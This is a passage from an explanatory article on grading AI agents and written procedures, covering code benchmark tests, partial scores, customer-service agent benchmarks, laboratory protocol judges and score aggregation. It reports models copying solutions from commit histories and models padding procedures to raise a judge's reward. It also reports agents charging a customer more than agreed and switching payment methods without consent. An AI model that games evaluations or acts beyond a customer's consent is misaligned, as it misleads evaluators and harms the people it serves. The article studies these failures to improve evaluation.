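| ACDEFG | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| ABCDEF | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A robot can load an undyed sample as easily as a dyed one, so the first check accepts everything. The sample with the fragment gives four correct verdicts, but the one without it gives two false accepts, because its correct result is an empty lane and a ruined experiment also produces an empty lane. At least one test case must therefore produce different results when the experiment fails and when it succeeds.

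A simulator could give the same verdicts as the bench if its programmer included the rules that undyed samples float away and that only the thermal cycler copies DNA. These rules correspond to the arrows D → E and B → D in the dependency graph, so leaving one out of the simulator has the same effect as leaving its arrow out of the graph.

Checking only the end state also misses ordering errors that cause failures partway through. Tests on a finished program pass even if the code that writes to a new database column went live before the column existed. To catch this kind of error, the grader has to run the program after each step. SWE-Milestone, the benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code, tests a copy of the program each time the agent submits a milestone.

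### What the tests of a code change show

Benchmarks like SWE-bench run two groups of tests, which the agent never sees. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the change. Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, pass before the change and should still pass afterwards. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains.

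Passing the tests is good evidence that a change is correct, but it isn't proof. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a change "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests, and reserve "correct" for one that makes the software do what it is supposed to do. A fail-to-pass test may cover only one example of the required behaviour, or depend on a message that only the original fix produces. A test can also run a faulty line without checking its result.

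The program that runs the tests can also be at fault, and it should run outside the code being graded. One early system for repairing PHP, a programming language, used the modified version of PHP to help judge that version's own tests.

### Partial scores from tests

Large changes rarely pass every test, so two benchmarks also measure partial progress. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, give agents the release notes for a Python project and ask them to turn one release into the next. There are 48 tasks, with an average of 81 fail-to-pass tests and 793 regression tests each. The partial score is

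Fix Rate = fail-to-pass tests passed ÷ all fail-to-pass tests

if every regression test passes, and 0 otherwise.

For SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues use a softer penalty. "Fixed" below is the number of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and "broken" is the number of regression tests that now fail:

recall = fixed ÷ all fail-to-pass tests

precision = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

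Suppose a task has 10 fail-to-pass tests and plenty of regression tests.

| What the agent does | Fix Rate | SWE-Milestone score | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes all 10, breaks none | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Fixes 8, breaks none | 0.80 | 0.89 | No |
| Fixes all 10, breaks 1 | 0 | 0.96 | No |
| Fixes 8, breaks 100 | 0 | 0.15 | No |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | No |

The two rules differ most in the third row. Le and colleagues argue that a valid update must not break what already worked, which is the right standard for code that is about to ship. The softer score is more useful for comparing agents that all break something, but 0.96 would be misleading if the one broken test covered logging in.

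Precision compares broken tests with fixed ones, so breaking even a small share of the regression tests can lower it sharply. An average SWE-Milestone task has about 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 regression tests. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 17 regression tests has a precision of 0.51, even though it broke less than 0.3% of the regression tests.

The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest SWE-Milestone score, 38.03%, but fully resolved only 8.46% of milestones in that setup. Gemini 3 Pro fully resolved the most, 13.37%, with a score of 24.25%. Newer models have since replaced both, but rankings can conflict in this way whenever partial progress is common and complete success is rare.

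On SWE-EVO, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each resolved one of 48 tasks in the agent program OpenHands. Their Fix Rates were 4.65% and 2.08%. Since one resolved task contributes 2.08%, gpt-oss-120b earned no credit on the other 47, where it either fixed no tests or broke something.

The agent program affects these results too. GLM-4.7 resolved 4.17% of the tasks in OpenHands and 39.58% in SWE-agent. The paper's abstract gives 25% as the best result, which doesn't match its table. With only 48 tasks, a result of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 39%, so small differences between models mean little.

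### Why the share of passed tests is a poor measure of progress

Fix Rate gives every test the same weight, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, but developers don't write tests in proportion to the work. One SWE-EVO task has 2,774 fail-to-pass tests, while about a fifth of the tasks have only one. Suppose a release contains five changes of similar size, and one of them has 60 of the 100 tests while the others have 10 each. An agent that makes only the heavily tested change scores 60%, and one that makes the other four scores 40%.

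Tests can also fail together. If a file that the whole program loads contains a misspelled import, no test can start, and a nearly finished job scores zero. Correcting one word might raise the score to 90%. When a test stopped passing, Deng and colleagues tracked it through all the later milestones. Of the events they recorded, 17% were tests that couldn't run because of an earlier logic error.

The opposite happens when later tests pass even though the earlier steps they depend on are unfinished, as in WEAVE's example of the missing database column. Li and colleagues call this "phantom credit".

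These problems need different remedies. If the grader averaged the tests within each change before averaging over the changes, the two agents described above would score 20% and 80%. The grader can handle the broken import by recording "did not run" separately from "ran and failed", which requires the test program to keep a list of the tests it found and a result for each. It also needs a gate to prevent phantom credit.

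### Tests that reject working code

The tests in these benchmarks usually come from the change that originally fixed the problem, so they may require details missing from the agent's instructions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task is to stop a date field from crashing when a user enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, prevents the crash but fails the test.

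To find such tasks, they had two language models read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks whose quality was already known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The Verified tasks had already been through a human review meant to remove this kind of fault.

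Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. After Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the strict requirements in the flagged Verified tasks, they regraded 2,186 patches (code changes) from the 30 best public submissions. These patches had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them now passed.

Some of those patches are probably wrong, because weaker tests also accept more incorrect code. One loosened test, for example, accepted a file path that the task gave no reason to accept. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed, most of them on five tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so the second step isn't independent of the first. The 61% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these patches that were unfairly rejected. Even so, the gap between 61% and 29% is strong evidence that the flagged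 tests reject a lot of working code.

OpenAI's audits found similar problems. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reviews 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, though these were hard tasks and don't represent the whole benchmark. In *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, an automated review judged 27.4% of the public Pro tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes. OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement of Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

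Some benchmarks are better. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied the same quality check to three benchmarks and kept 461 of the 731 tasks in Pro, but 278 of 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 of 113 in DeepSWE.

Strict tests matter more as models improve, because more of the remaining unsolved tasks are faulty. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 5% of the Verified tasks that nearly all the top submissions solved, and 85% of those that none solved. A developer who studies only a strong model's failures may mostly see mistakes in the tests.

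### Tests that accept broken code

Weak tests cause the opposite error. Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified by creating plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. Among the top 30 submissions, the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and every submission changed rank.

But adding tests can create new false rejects. Wu and colleagues report that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests SWE-ABS first added were tied to details of the reference patch.

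By a rough calculation, the two kinds of error partly cancel. From Aggarwal and Hu's figures, a typical top-30 submission resolves about 373 of the 500 tasks. Rejecting 20% of those would remove about 75, while accepting every patch that passed the loosened tests would add a median of 45. These numbers are approximate because the two projects may have used different lists of top submissions. A total score can therefore be accurate enough to compare models even when many individual verdicts are wrong, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to use a particular patch.

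An agent can also pass a sound test without solving the problem. The Decoder reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats how an agent reached its result as a separate question, because a benchmark can verify the result without establishing that the agent properly gathered the information it used. SWE-EVO blocks internet access during its tests so that agents cannot look up the later code.

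### Passing by doing nothing

For agents that operate a database, the grader can compare the final database with the expected one. τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service, does this and sometimes also checks the agent's replies for required text. The agent can look up the customer or the flight first without affecting its score.

The method works poorly when the right result is no change. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should check the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Some tasks also require a piece of text as short as "4", which an agent can supply by sending the customer all the data it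 has.

This makes some published scores look much less impressive. In the study of τ-bench by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 60% of airline attempts, Kimi-K2-Thinking 48% and Mistral-Large-3 40%. But an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the tasks in all four attempts, more than Kimi (28%) or Mistral (18%). The two studies may have used different versions of the tasks, so the comparison is rough.

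Code benchmarks avoid this problem because at least one test must fail before the change, so an empty patch can't pass. When a task should end in a refusal, no test of the database can rule out an agent that does nothing, so the grader has to check something else, such as whether the agent looked up the booking and gave the customer the correct reason. Running a do-nothing agent once also takes little effort, and publishing its score beside the others shows readers how much an agent can score without doing anything.

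### Correct results that hide broken rules

Cao and colleagues also recalculated the τ-bench scores without the successes that involved violations. Under their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a run keeps its success only if it meets six further conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- It described the policy accurately.
- It did what it said it had done.
- It reported data accurately.
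- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Model and task area | Success | Success without violations | All four attempts succeed | All four succeed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
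| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

When violations counted, reliable success, meaning success in all four attempts, fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and Mistral lost its lead over Kimi on retail tasks.

Some of the hidden violations were serious. In one run, a passenger agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but the agent charged $209. The final database matched the expected one, so the run passed. In another, the agent promised to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to cancel. The simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could do it, and the benchmark recorded a success because the database hadn't changed.

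GPT-5, a language model, judged the violations. Automatic checks and human reviewers confirmed about 89% to 95% of the violations it reported, but these checks don't show how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which had the fewest violations. Failing any of the six conditions cancels a success, so a small misstatement about baggage counts as much as an unauthorised charge. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work.

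Test designers can make some of these violations impossible. If the refund tool does not work until the agent has verified the customer, skipping the check stops the refund, and the final database shows the failure. The rule then works like a physical prerequisite, but this is possible only for rules that software can enforce. In one τ-bench run, the booking system rejected a travel certificate as payment for a flight change, and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The system enforced its certificate rule but could not detect that the customer hadn't agreed to the gift card. Catching that requires an ordering rule or a judge that reads the conversation.

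### Robots and simulated laboratories

A protocol written for people has to be translated before a machine can run it. In LabCompiler, Li and colleagues first use language models to check the protocol for faults and repair them, in up to 12 rounds of revision. The system then converts the text into a graph of operations and expresses the operations using 26 types of standard action, such as transferring a liquid or reading a plate. It groups related actions and assigns each group to one of 45 supported devices. A person carries out any group that no device can handle.

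The system writes code for each device only after this. It checks the code against the device's limits and the available materials, and runs it in a simulator if one exists. It rejects code that fails these checks.

Such checks can confirm that a robot has enough liquid, that the right plate is in the right place and that the machine can perform each action. Li and colleagues warn that code can pass them all and still carry out a scientifically invalid experiment. The table below illustrates this with faults they planted in protocols to test their repair system. Its last column is inferred from how such checks generally work, not taken from their experiments.

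| Planted fault | Example | What a check of the robot code could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Incubate at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | Nothing, if the incubator can reach 4 °C |
| Missing step | Wash labelled cells without first stopping the labelling reaction | Nothing, unless the simulator tracks that reaction |
| Inconsistent steps | Prepare one number of samples, then use reagents for another | A shortage, if the simulator tracks volumes |
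| Vague instruction | "Add an appropriate amount of buffer" | A missing number, unless the translator invents one |

The first two faults are the most likely to ruin an experiment without anyone noticing and the hardest for a machine check to find, so LabCompiler reviews the science before it writes any code. A pass from the whole system therefore combines a mechanical check of the code with a language model's opinion of the biology, and the opinion is less reliable.

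Simulators that track materials can do better. The simulated laboratory that Tamari and colleagues built for annotators flagged any operation that lacked an input. If a simulator of this kind treated "amplified DNA" as a separate material that only the thermal cycler can produce, it would reject ACDEFG at the step that mixes that material with dye. Checking whether the primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts, match the fragment would still require a trial at the bench.

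Tests where agents carry out experiments themselves have a different problem: most runs fail. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of 35 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 35.7%, while the DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and GLM agents succeeded on at most 8.6%. Those four never succeeded on tasks where the agent had to find the best settings by experiment, so their success rates can't show which of them is closest to succeeding. The benchmark also gives process scores, which ranged from 64.4 to 16.3 and put the seven agents in the same overall order as their success rates.

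A laboratory choosing between protocols can sensibly run the machine checks first, since they cost almost nothing, and then do bench tests only on the protocols that pass. A rejected protocol still needs a second look. It may be unworkable, or the laboratory may just lack a suitable machine for a step, which a technician would have to do by hand.

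## Judging written procedures that cannot be run

Graders have to judge most written protocols by reading them, because trying out each one would take too much time and material. Expert graders are often expensive, so Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried automated grading for laboratory protocols written by language models.

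A good reader can accept a valid step order that nobody listed in advance and notice a wrong temperature that a robot would accept. But both people and models can miss a fatal fault in a fluently written procedure.

### The critical-failure rule

One way to turn reading into a score is to ask whether anything in the procedure would stop it from reaching its goal. The judge lists every critical failure, and the procedure passes only if the list is empty. For a set of procedures,

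score = procedures with no critical failure ÷ all procedures

Chang and colleagues treat an omission, an extra action, a contradiction or severe vagueness as critical if it prevents the goal or makes the instructions unusable. Other differences from the reference don't count. If the goal is to make a terracotta pot as a gift, for example, any gift message will do.

| Candidate | Critical failure | Verdict |
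|---|---|---|
| CABDEFG | None | Pass |
| ABCEDFG | The sample goes into the gel without dye and floats away | Fail |
| ACDEFG | Nothing copies the DNA | Fail |
| ABCDEF | Nobody looks at the gel, so there is no result | Fail |

All four verdicts are correct, but they depend on the judge knowing what the dye does. The last verdict also depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal were "separate the PCR product on a gel", ABCDEF should pass. Even with the right goal, a lenient judge might assume that anyone who runs a gel will look at it. The goal should therefore name the result the reader needs, such as knowing whether the sample contains the fragment.

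### How far judges agree with people

How2Everything applies this rule to 7,000 test procedures, 500 from each of 14 topics such as food, law and electronics. The model being tested receives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps to write. The judge then compares the model's answer with a reference procedure from the web.

To test the judges, Chang and colleagues had three people mark 200 answers. In early trials, many annotators either called every difference from the reference critical or missed obvious faults because the text read smoothly. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.273. With better training material and a qualification test, it rose to 0.593.

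That figure measures agreement on whether a procedure contains any critical failure. When annotators also had to agree on where the first failure was, alpha fell to 0.307. One likely reason is that two readers can see the same fault, and agree that the procedure fails, but place the fault at different steps. In ACDEFG, one reader might blame C, because the thermal cycler should have run by then, and another might blame D, the first step that needs the copied DNA. In ABCEDFG, readers could blame E for coming too early or D for coming too late.

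Five language models agreed with the majority of the annotators on 76.5% to 83.0% of the answers, and GPT-5 did best. Each annotator agreed with the other two 84.7% to 88.5% of the time. Chang and colleagues then trained a smaller, open 8-billion-parameter model on about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with people 80.5% of the time, and anyone can rerun it cheaply.

*StepBench*, which takes its procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, adopts the same rule and trains its own small judge in a similar way. The two projects report similar error rates:

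| Judge | Agreement with people | Faulty procedures passed | Sound procedures failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on How2Everything | 83.0% | 16% | 18% |
| Small judge on How2Everything | 80.5% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5 on StepBench | 85.5% | 13% | 16% |
| Small judge on StepBench | 82.5% | 20% | 15% |

These error rates are tolerable for comparing models over thousands of procedures, but high for judging a single one. If half of all procedures are sound, about 80% of those the small How2Everything judge passes will actually be sound. If only 30% are sound, the figure drops to 63%, because the judge has more faulty procedures to pass by mistake.

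Chang and colleagues also left out procedures that require specialist knowledge when they chose the 200 answers. The agreement figures therefore come from everyday tasks. A judge may do worse on a laboratory protocol, where only a specialist might recognise the detail that makes the procedure fail.

### Training a model on the verdicts

Chang and colleagues used the small judge's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. All three models they trained improved by more than 10 points:

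| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3% | 37.9% |

The same judge produced both the reward and these scores, so the models could have learned to raise its scores without writing better procedures. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the trained models higher, which makes this less likely, though all three judges could share a bias.

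Length was a bigger problem. In early experiments, rewording a procedure to make it longer could raise its score even when the content stayed the same. The main training runs therefore included a separate reward for staying close to the reference length. Without that reward, the models wrote 1.34 to 1.53 times as much as the reference, and their scores rose sharply. Anyone who trains on a judge's verdicts should check whether padding alone raises the score.

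A model might also do well by remembering the web page that supplied the reference. To test this, the team trained two models on the source pages up to ten times. The models became much better at predicting the text of the pages, but the smaller model's score rose by at most 3.3 points and the larger model's by at most 6.1. Most of a model's score must therefore come from something other than remembering the source.

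### How StepBench treats changes of order

*StepBench* instructs its judge to accept differences in order that don't affect the outcome. In one example, the reference procedure for photographing a moving subject sets the shutter speed before the light sensitivity, and the answer does the reverse. This is fine because both settings are in place when the photographer presses the button. In another example, a chemist makes an alkyl chloride by heating an alcohol with a reagent. The reference uses a drying agent at the end, but the answer adds it before heating, and the judge should count this as a critical failure.

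The judge should also accept harmless extra steps, and the omission of steps that another step clearly implies. One answer in the benchmark explains how to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour by sifting it several times. It fails because it omits the step of replacing some of the flour with cornstarch, which sifting can't make up for.

Under these rules, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid plans for 92.1% of the tasks, the highest share among 14 configurations of 12 models. The benchmark also has five narrower tests, four of which need no judge because each has a known answer:

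| Test | Best score |
|---|---|
| Choose the missing last step from four options | 78.8% |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 78.2% |
| Find a step that came from another procedure | 71.1% |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% |
| Write the next step (scored by the judge) | 79.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at restoring the order of steps, but its accuracy fell from 86.8% on procedures with two steps to 33.1% on those with nine or more. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably valid orders, since this test accepts only the reference order.

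Models that were better at restoring the order also tended to write more valid plans, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 14 configurations. The other four tests had correlations of 0.85 to 0.95, so general ability may explain most of the relationship. The reordering test takes few resources and is still useful for choosing models for a full evaluation, but it can't show whether a particular plan is valid.

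For 214 procedures published in 2026, the share of valid plans was on average 16.2 points lower than for older ones, after adjusting for topic and length. Memorisation of the older pages could explain some of the drop. But the newer goals were also shorter and probably less specific, which may have made the reference harder to match.

### Judging each step of a biology protocol

A pass or fail for the whole procedure doesn't show which step to fix. BioPRM, the model that Shao and colleagues trained to find and label faulty steps in biology protocols, gives a verdict on each step and another on the whole protocol. It works without a reference protocol, so it can't reject an answer merely for differing from one.

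The test set has 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 1,342 are faulty. A verifier that called every step correct would be right 88.5% of the time without finding any faults. Shao and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines two other measures:

precision = faulty steps flagged ÷ all steps flagged

recall = faulty steps flagged ÷ all faulty steps

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

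BioPRM flagged about 1,110 steps, and 943 of them were faulty, a precision of 85.0%. Its recall was 70.3% and its F1 was 76.9%. The next table compares BioPRM with three general models that received written instructions but no special training.

| Verifier | F1 on steps | Faulty protocols flagged | Correct protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 76.9% | 79.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 57.7% | 50.6% | 9.5% |
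| GPT-6-luna | 47.8% | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude-sonnet-5 | 43.5% | 75.5% | 50.0% |

GPT-6-luna caught almost as many faulty protocols as BioPRM, but it also rejected 43% of the correct ones. If nine out of ten protocols submitted to a laboratory were correct, only about one in six of GPT-6-luna's rejections would be justified, compared with about half of BioPRM's.

Shao and colleagues say that they tested every model on the same set, but GPT-6-luna's figures can't come from all 2,649 protocols, so its comparison with BioPRM is less direct than it looks. At its reported detection and false alarm rates, GPT-6-luna would have a precision of 63% on whole protocols in the full set, not the published 56.7%. Its protocol results exactly fit a sample of 265, about a tenth of the set. On a sample of that size, the 43% false alarm rate has a margin of error of about 8 points. If GPT-6-luna detected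 faulty steps and raised false alarms at the same rates on the full set, its F1 on steps would be about 51%, still far below BioPRM's.

The general models also had to answer with a single digit and no explanation, which may have hurt their performance. BioPRM had a further advantage because language models planted the faults in both its training data and the test. It was trained on more than 11,000 faulty protocols of the same kind, while the other models were trained on none. The test protocols have at most seven steps. BioPRM's lead may be much smaller on longer protocols with mistakes that scientists make.

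### Finding a planted mistake

BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, tests whether a model can find a mistake in a protocol that would make the experiment fail. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it covers 11 techniques, including PCR, and the model must ignore harmless changes to the protocol. Another language model grades the open-ended answers.

| Model or group | Score |
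|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 7.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 37.0% |
| Human experts | 38.4% |
| Grok 4 | 47% |

The scores for Claude and GPT-4o come from Ivanov, and those for Llama and gpt-oss from the preparedness report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the human and Grok 4 scores. The score for Grok 4.1 Thinking is from *BioLP-Bench*, a page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored lower than Grok 4, possibly because the two tests used different settings or graders. All these models are at least a year old, so today's best models may do much better.

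Ivanov also points out that similar tests can give very different results. On ProtocolQA, another test of protocol troubleshooting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and GPT-4o scored 53%. On BioLP-bench, GPT-4o's score was more than twice Claude's. A good score on one test of protocol reading is therefore weak evidence that a model will judge protocols well in general.

Sivakumar and colleagues describe BioLP-bench as a test with a critical mistake planted in every protocol, so even a high score wouldn't show how often a judge rejects sound protocols. A judge also needs to be tested on protocols without mistakes, where GPT-6-luna did badly.

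A judge can also reject a faulty protocol for the wrong reason. It might fail ABCEDFG for having no positive control and never notice the missing dye. Li and colleagues guard against this in their tests of LabCompiler by asking for a repair as well as the type of fault. A complete repair earns 2 points, a repair with a minor gap earns 1, and one that leaves the fault in place or adds a serious new one earns 0. For ABCEDFG, moving the dye step before the loading step would earn 2 points, while adding a control would earn 0 because it leaves the fault in place.

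### Do judges notice swapped steps?

None of these studies reports how often a judge notices that two correct steps are in the wrong order. There is only indirect evidence.

How2Everything and StepBench compared their judges with humans on mistakes that models happened to make, and neither reports agreement separately for order mistakes. The StepBench instructions explain how the judge should treat changes of order, but a judge that follows them on the drying agent example may not be able to apply them elsewhere.

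In BioPRM, "state" errors are unmet prerequisites. They include some order mistakes, such as loading a gel before adding dye, but also missing steps and materials that are no longer available. BioPRM's detection rate for swapped steps alone could therefore be higher or lower than its 49% for all state errors. The second stage of its training compared pairs of protocols that differed in one detail of one step. A swap changes two steps, so none of those pairs differed by a swap.

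LabCompiler's four kinds of planted fault, listed in the previous section, don't include a simple swap of steps. In StepBench's reordering test, the model is told that the order needs fixing, while a judge has to notice the problem unprompted. Even with that help, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't match the reference order for 13% of the two-step procedures, though a few of those pairs may work in either order.

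Judges may also make the opposite mistake. In the recipe tests described earlier, language models often said that two independent steps had to stay in order. A judge with the same tendency would catch fatal swaps but also reject harmless ones.

Anyone with a dependency graph can test a judge for both problems. Swapping each pair of neighbouring steps in ABCDEFG produces six protocols. Two of them, ACBDEFG and ABDCEFG, still work, and the other four fail. A judge that rejects any change from the reference would get four of the six right, and one that ignores order would get two. Evaluators should therefore report the results for harmless and fatal swaps separately, over many procedures.

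The wording of the test protocols also affects how hard an error is to catch. If step E says "load the dyed sample", moving it before D creates an obvious contradiction because no dyed sample exists yet, and a judge could catch that without knowing what the dye is for. Changing the instruction to "load 10 µL of the sample" makes the test harder and closer to what a careless author might write.

A simple reference list may also give the judge too little information. StepBench tells its judge to rely on the goal and the reference and to use as little outside knowledge as possible, but the reference ABCDEFG doesn't show that C can move and D can't. Adding two notes, "cast the gel at any time before loading" and "mix in the dye before loading", would let the judge tell the harmless reordering from the one that makes the procedure fail.

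### When the reference is too narrow

How2Everything and StepBench both treat the reference as one good procedure among several, but their judges can still penalise a sound alternative. In one example from the StepBench instructions, a recipe for red lentil dhal, the soaking time is 8 hours in the reference and 30 minutes in the answer. The instructions class this difference as critical, though many cooks soak red lentils briefly or not at all. The answer would fail anyway, because it doesn't use the oven that the goal requires, but a judge that follows this example may reject other good recipes over differences in timing.

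The same instructions treat a second shampoo at the end of a lice treatment as a critical failure because the reference has only one. The extra wash may waste time, but the instructions don't explain how it would stop the treatment from working.

References can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 judged 96.6% of the How2Everything references capable of reaching their goals, but it had also extracted and filtered them. For StepBench, people checked 200 of the references that GPT-4.1 had edited, and a majority of the checkers approved 81.5% of them. The two checks used different criteria, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But if nearly a fifth of the StepBench references have steps missing, unnecessary or out of order, some StepBench verdicts will be wrong even when the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

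How2Everything reduces the number of alternatives by telling the model which resources to use and how many steps to write. This makes answers easier to compare but the test less like real use, where nobody knows in advance how many steps a good answer needs.

A judge of a laboratory protocol should have to explain how each difference from the reference would prevent the protocol from achieving its goal. The judge can fail ABCEDFG because the sample will float out of the well, but should not fail CABDEFG just because the reference casts the gel later. An expert can check such an explanation much faster than the whole protocol, and a rejection without one should be rechecked.

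### What a single verdict hides

Under the critical-failure rule, ABCEDFG, ACDEFG and ABCDEF all fail, although a missing photograph is much easier to fix than a missing PCR. A protocol with one critical failure also gets the same score as a protocol with ten, so a developer could remove nine of the ten without changing the score.

Longer procedures are also harder to pass because each step is another chance to fail. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a critical failure, the pass rate falls from 70% for seven steps to 46% for 15. Chang and colleagues found that the number of steps was the strongest predictor of difficulty among the properties they examined. A model's overall score can therefore change just because the test contains more short or long procedures, so it helps to report results by length.

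The judge's list of failures supplies some of the missing detail, as separate checklist marks do. Counting the failures is less reliable, because one judge may list only the missing PCR while another also lists the empty gel it causes.

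## Combining step results into a reported score

Evaluators who mark each step must then combine the marks into a reported score. Two evaluators with identical marks can report very different scores if they combine the marks differently, and may even disagree about which model is better.

### Whether a good step can make up for a bad one

Researchers who study examinations distinguish two ways of combining marks. In compensatory scoring, strength in one part offsets weakness in another, as in an average. In conjunctive scoring, a candidate must pass every essential part.

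Conjunctive scoring suits most procedures because a well-run gel can't make up for a skipped PCR. Compensatory scoring makes more sense when each part has value by itself. For example, a software release with five unrelated bug fixes is still useful if only four work.

Some clinical tests combine a percentage threshold with a requirement to get every critical step right. In a Nigerian training programme described in *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, trainees had to get every critical step and at least 80% of the non-critical steps right. In the catheter study, most of the incompetent residents who passed the checklists had breached sterility or lost control of the guidewire, so a rule like this could have failed them.

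With conjunctive scoring, one unreliable mark can decide the result. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students who had to pass three tests. Each test had a reliability above 0.75, where 1 means no measurement error. But if the students had taken an equivalent set of tests, the chance-corrected agreement between the two overall pass/fail decisions would have been only 0.47. This is partly because few students failed, so a few changed decisions would lower the agreement substantially.

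Onishi (2018) reports a larger contrast for a four-part Japanese medical examination. The combined score had a reliability of 0.86 when the parts could compensate for one another, while pass/fail decisions had a consistency of 0.33 when candidates had to pass all four. The gap exaggerates the effect of the rule because score reliability and decision consistency are different measures.

Retakes make a conjunctive rule more lenient. Möltner and colleagues estimate that if students could repeat each test twice, about half of those below the required standard would still pass. Benchmarks that count the best of several attempts have the same problem. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

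### Five rules on the same marks

Suppose a judge marks each of seven essential steps from 0 to 1, and a step needs 0.8 to pass. One protocol is slightly vague throughout and gets 0.9 for every step. Another gets 1 for six steps and 0.3 for the seventh, where the temperature is badly wrong.

| Rule | Slightly vague throughout | One bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.30 |
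| Product | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Mean, capped at 0.50 if an essential step fails | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The minimum distinguishes the two protocols, which the mean can't do, but it ignores every step except the worst. A protocol with seven bad steps would also score 0.30, and fixing six of them wouldn't raise its score.

The product depends on how many steps the author divides the work into. If the vague protocol had 12 steps instead of seven, each still marked 0.9, its product would fall to 0.28, below that of the protocol with the wrong temperature. Multiplying makes sense when the marks are probabilities of independent events, but a mark of 0.9 for clarity doesn't mean the step has a 90% chance of working.

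When every mark is 0 or 1, the minimum, the product and the all-or-nothing rule give the same result. The next table applies the rules to the PCR candidates, using step marks from the gate on presence and order.

| Candidate | Mean | Minimum, product or all-or-nothing | Mean with a cap of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CABDEFG (works) | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| ABCEDFG | 0.57 | 0 | 0.50 |
| ACDEFG | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
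| ABCDEF | 0.86 | 0 | 0.50 |

The cap keeps every failed protocol's score well below that of a working one while preserving some information about progress. It also hides the difference between ABCEDFG, which loses the sample, and ABCDEF, which is missing only a photograph.

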